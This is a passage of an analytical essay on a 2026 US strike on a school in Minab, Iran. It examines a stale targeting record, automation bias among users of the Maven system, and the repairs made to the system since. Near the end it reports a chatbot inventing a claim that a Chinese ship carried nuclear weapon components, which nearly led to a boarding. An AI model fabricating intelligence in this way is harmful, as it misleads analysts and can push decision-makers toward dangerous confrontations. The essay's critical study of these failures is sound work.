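Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data, so the company may have delivered what the Pentagon ordered. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features to prevent such harm, and so do not get them. This fits Ding's argument that accidents often begin with what a military asks its contractors to build.

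If Bloomberg's sources are right, some users showed automation bias by relying on Maven for a warning it was not built to give and taking the lack of a warning as reassurance. The crew of the USS Gettysburg made a similar mistake when they trusted their equipment to mark friendly aircraft. The Maven users' reliance on a missing warning was an omission error, though following Maven's recommendation was also a commission error.

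The evidence for this is still second-hand, from anonymous sources describing a secret review. Officials may also prefer to blame users' trust in a new tool rather than decisions by senior commanders or years of neglect in their own agencies. The evidence that the record was stale is much stronger, because it includes satellite images and several accounts. The stale record was probably the main cause, while over-reliance on Maven was one of several reasons it went uncorrected.

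Retired General David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. That is probably true, since Pentagon officials insist that Maven cannot authorise strikes. But that does not show what the person examined before approving the target. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

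The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran judged the United States as a whole, not the software or a particular officer. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes. Torpey quotes the mission's finding that the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The mission thought the United States had known of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and had acted recklessly. The Pentagon declined to comment on the report.

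### More time with the same record

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, and that this will lead to mistakes. Bloomberg's sources said the pace of the opening attack reduced the time for additional confirmations. But more time would have helped only if reviewers had used it to check a source other than the false record.

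If a reviewer sees only the database entry, the coordinates and a summary based on that entry, all three will agree because they have the same origin. Having an hour to review them instead of a minute may only make the reviewer more confident. The two Patriot batteries in 2003 had the same problem when their radars seemed to confirm a missile that probably did not exist.

Albergotti similarly argues that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared current photographs with older ones.

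But the dates complicate this explanation. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, at least a year after the walls, the play area and the painted playground appeared. If that is right, even the old imagery should have shown signs of a school. The reviewers may have had a poor image, or only a description of one, or they may have looked at a good image while expecting to see a naval base. In the last case, more time could have helped, but so could a simple instruction to look for signs of civilian use.

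Reviewers could easily have found other evidence in public sources that the label was doubtful. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

By a rough estimate, such a check was feasible. At ten minutes per site to look at a recent image and search public maps, checking 1,000 sites would take about 167 hours. That is just over two eight-hour days for Central Command's old civilian-harm team of ten, or 21 such days for the one person left. Harder cases would take longer, and a search in English might miss a school listed only in Persian, but planners had far longer than two days to prepare a list that the United States had compiled over decades.

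With more time, reviewers would therefore probably have found the error by searching independently, but probably not by only rereading the target folder. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who used to lead Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that military targeting had withered as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could hardly find people for such jobs as early as 2017. Such a shortage makes the failure easier to understand, but commanders who knew they lacked skilled people could have chosen a smaller first-day list.

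### Central Command's repairs

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which summarises another Bloomberg report. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military also added more open-source (publicly available) intelligence and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

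Someone familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies. This is encouraging, but it does not show how many the functions missed.

The changes will reduce the military's dependence on its old records only if the AI uses information that does not come from them. Comparing a database entry with a summary of the same entry would not reveal a mistake, but comparing it with recent images, maps and websites could. Using public information is therefore probably the most valuable change, at least for a school with a website. It will help less with a clinic that has no online presence, and finding nothing about a building is not good evidence that soldiers are using it.

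The new checks could also encourage the kind of trust that Bloomberg's sources described. Before the strike, users were wrong to expect Maven to flag stale records. It now flags some, so reviewers have a better reason to treat an unflagged target as safe.

Suppose 30 records in a list of 1,000 are out of date, and reviewers working without the AI find half of them, leaving 15. Adding an AI check that finds 80% would leave three if the reviewers worked as carefully as before and their misses were independent of the AI's. If the reviewers stopped searching and relied entirely on the AI, six would remain, which is still an improvement. But if they relied entirely on an AI that found only 40%, 18 would remain, more than without it.

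These rates are invented, but the military could estimate the real ones by planting errors and by checking a random sample of unflagged targets by hand. Lewis told O'Connor that a military cannot tell whether its tools make things better or worse unless it assesses the effects of its AI-assisted operations.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and an analyst takes the school off one strike list, the false entry may remain in MIDB for the next planner to find. The correction in the analyst's 2019 note also stayed outside the official record. A more lasting fix would require someone to investigate each flag and update the database within a set time.

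Some officials want more automation as well as better connections between databases. The Decoder reports that targeting experts hope for automatic comparisons with public services such as Google Maps, with people reviewing the anomalies. This is a sensible use of software, because a computer can repeat a tedious search thousands of times consistently. But accuracy would improve little if commanders used the time saved to approve still more targets.

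By July, Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted, according to Axios's sources. Feldstein argued that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. Commanders who are running out of targets may feel pressure to accept sites with weaker evidence, as Israeli officers said they did in Gaza. There is no public evidence that Central Command did so, but a count of targets struck would not show it.

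### A false report about a Chinese ship

Trusting AI too much can also be dangerous when there is only one case to check. In September 2026, news outlets reported that an American special operations analyst had used a chatbot to research a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East. According to Torpey, the chatbot produced a false claim that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran, and the U.S. military nearly boarded it.

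Walker (2026) explains in *AI-Generated “Intel” Nearly Sparked US War With China* that a human produced the analysis but relied on the AI model's false claims. The headline is somewhat speculative. A boarding would not necessarily have led to war, though it could have caused a serious confrontation between two nuclear powers.

Readers who would be suspicious of a chatbot's answer may accept the same claim in an analyst's report, especially if the report does not show the claim's source. Intelligence reports in Israel created a similar problem when they did not distinguish an algorithm's recommendations from a person's.

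The ship report needed a different check from the one that could have saved the school at Minab. A language model can invent a claim that has no source, so a reviewer who asked for the intercept, photograph or shipping document behind the ship report should have found nothing. At Minab, the same request would have turned up a real entry in an official database, so the reviewer would also have had to ask when someone last confirmed that the entry was still accurate.
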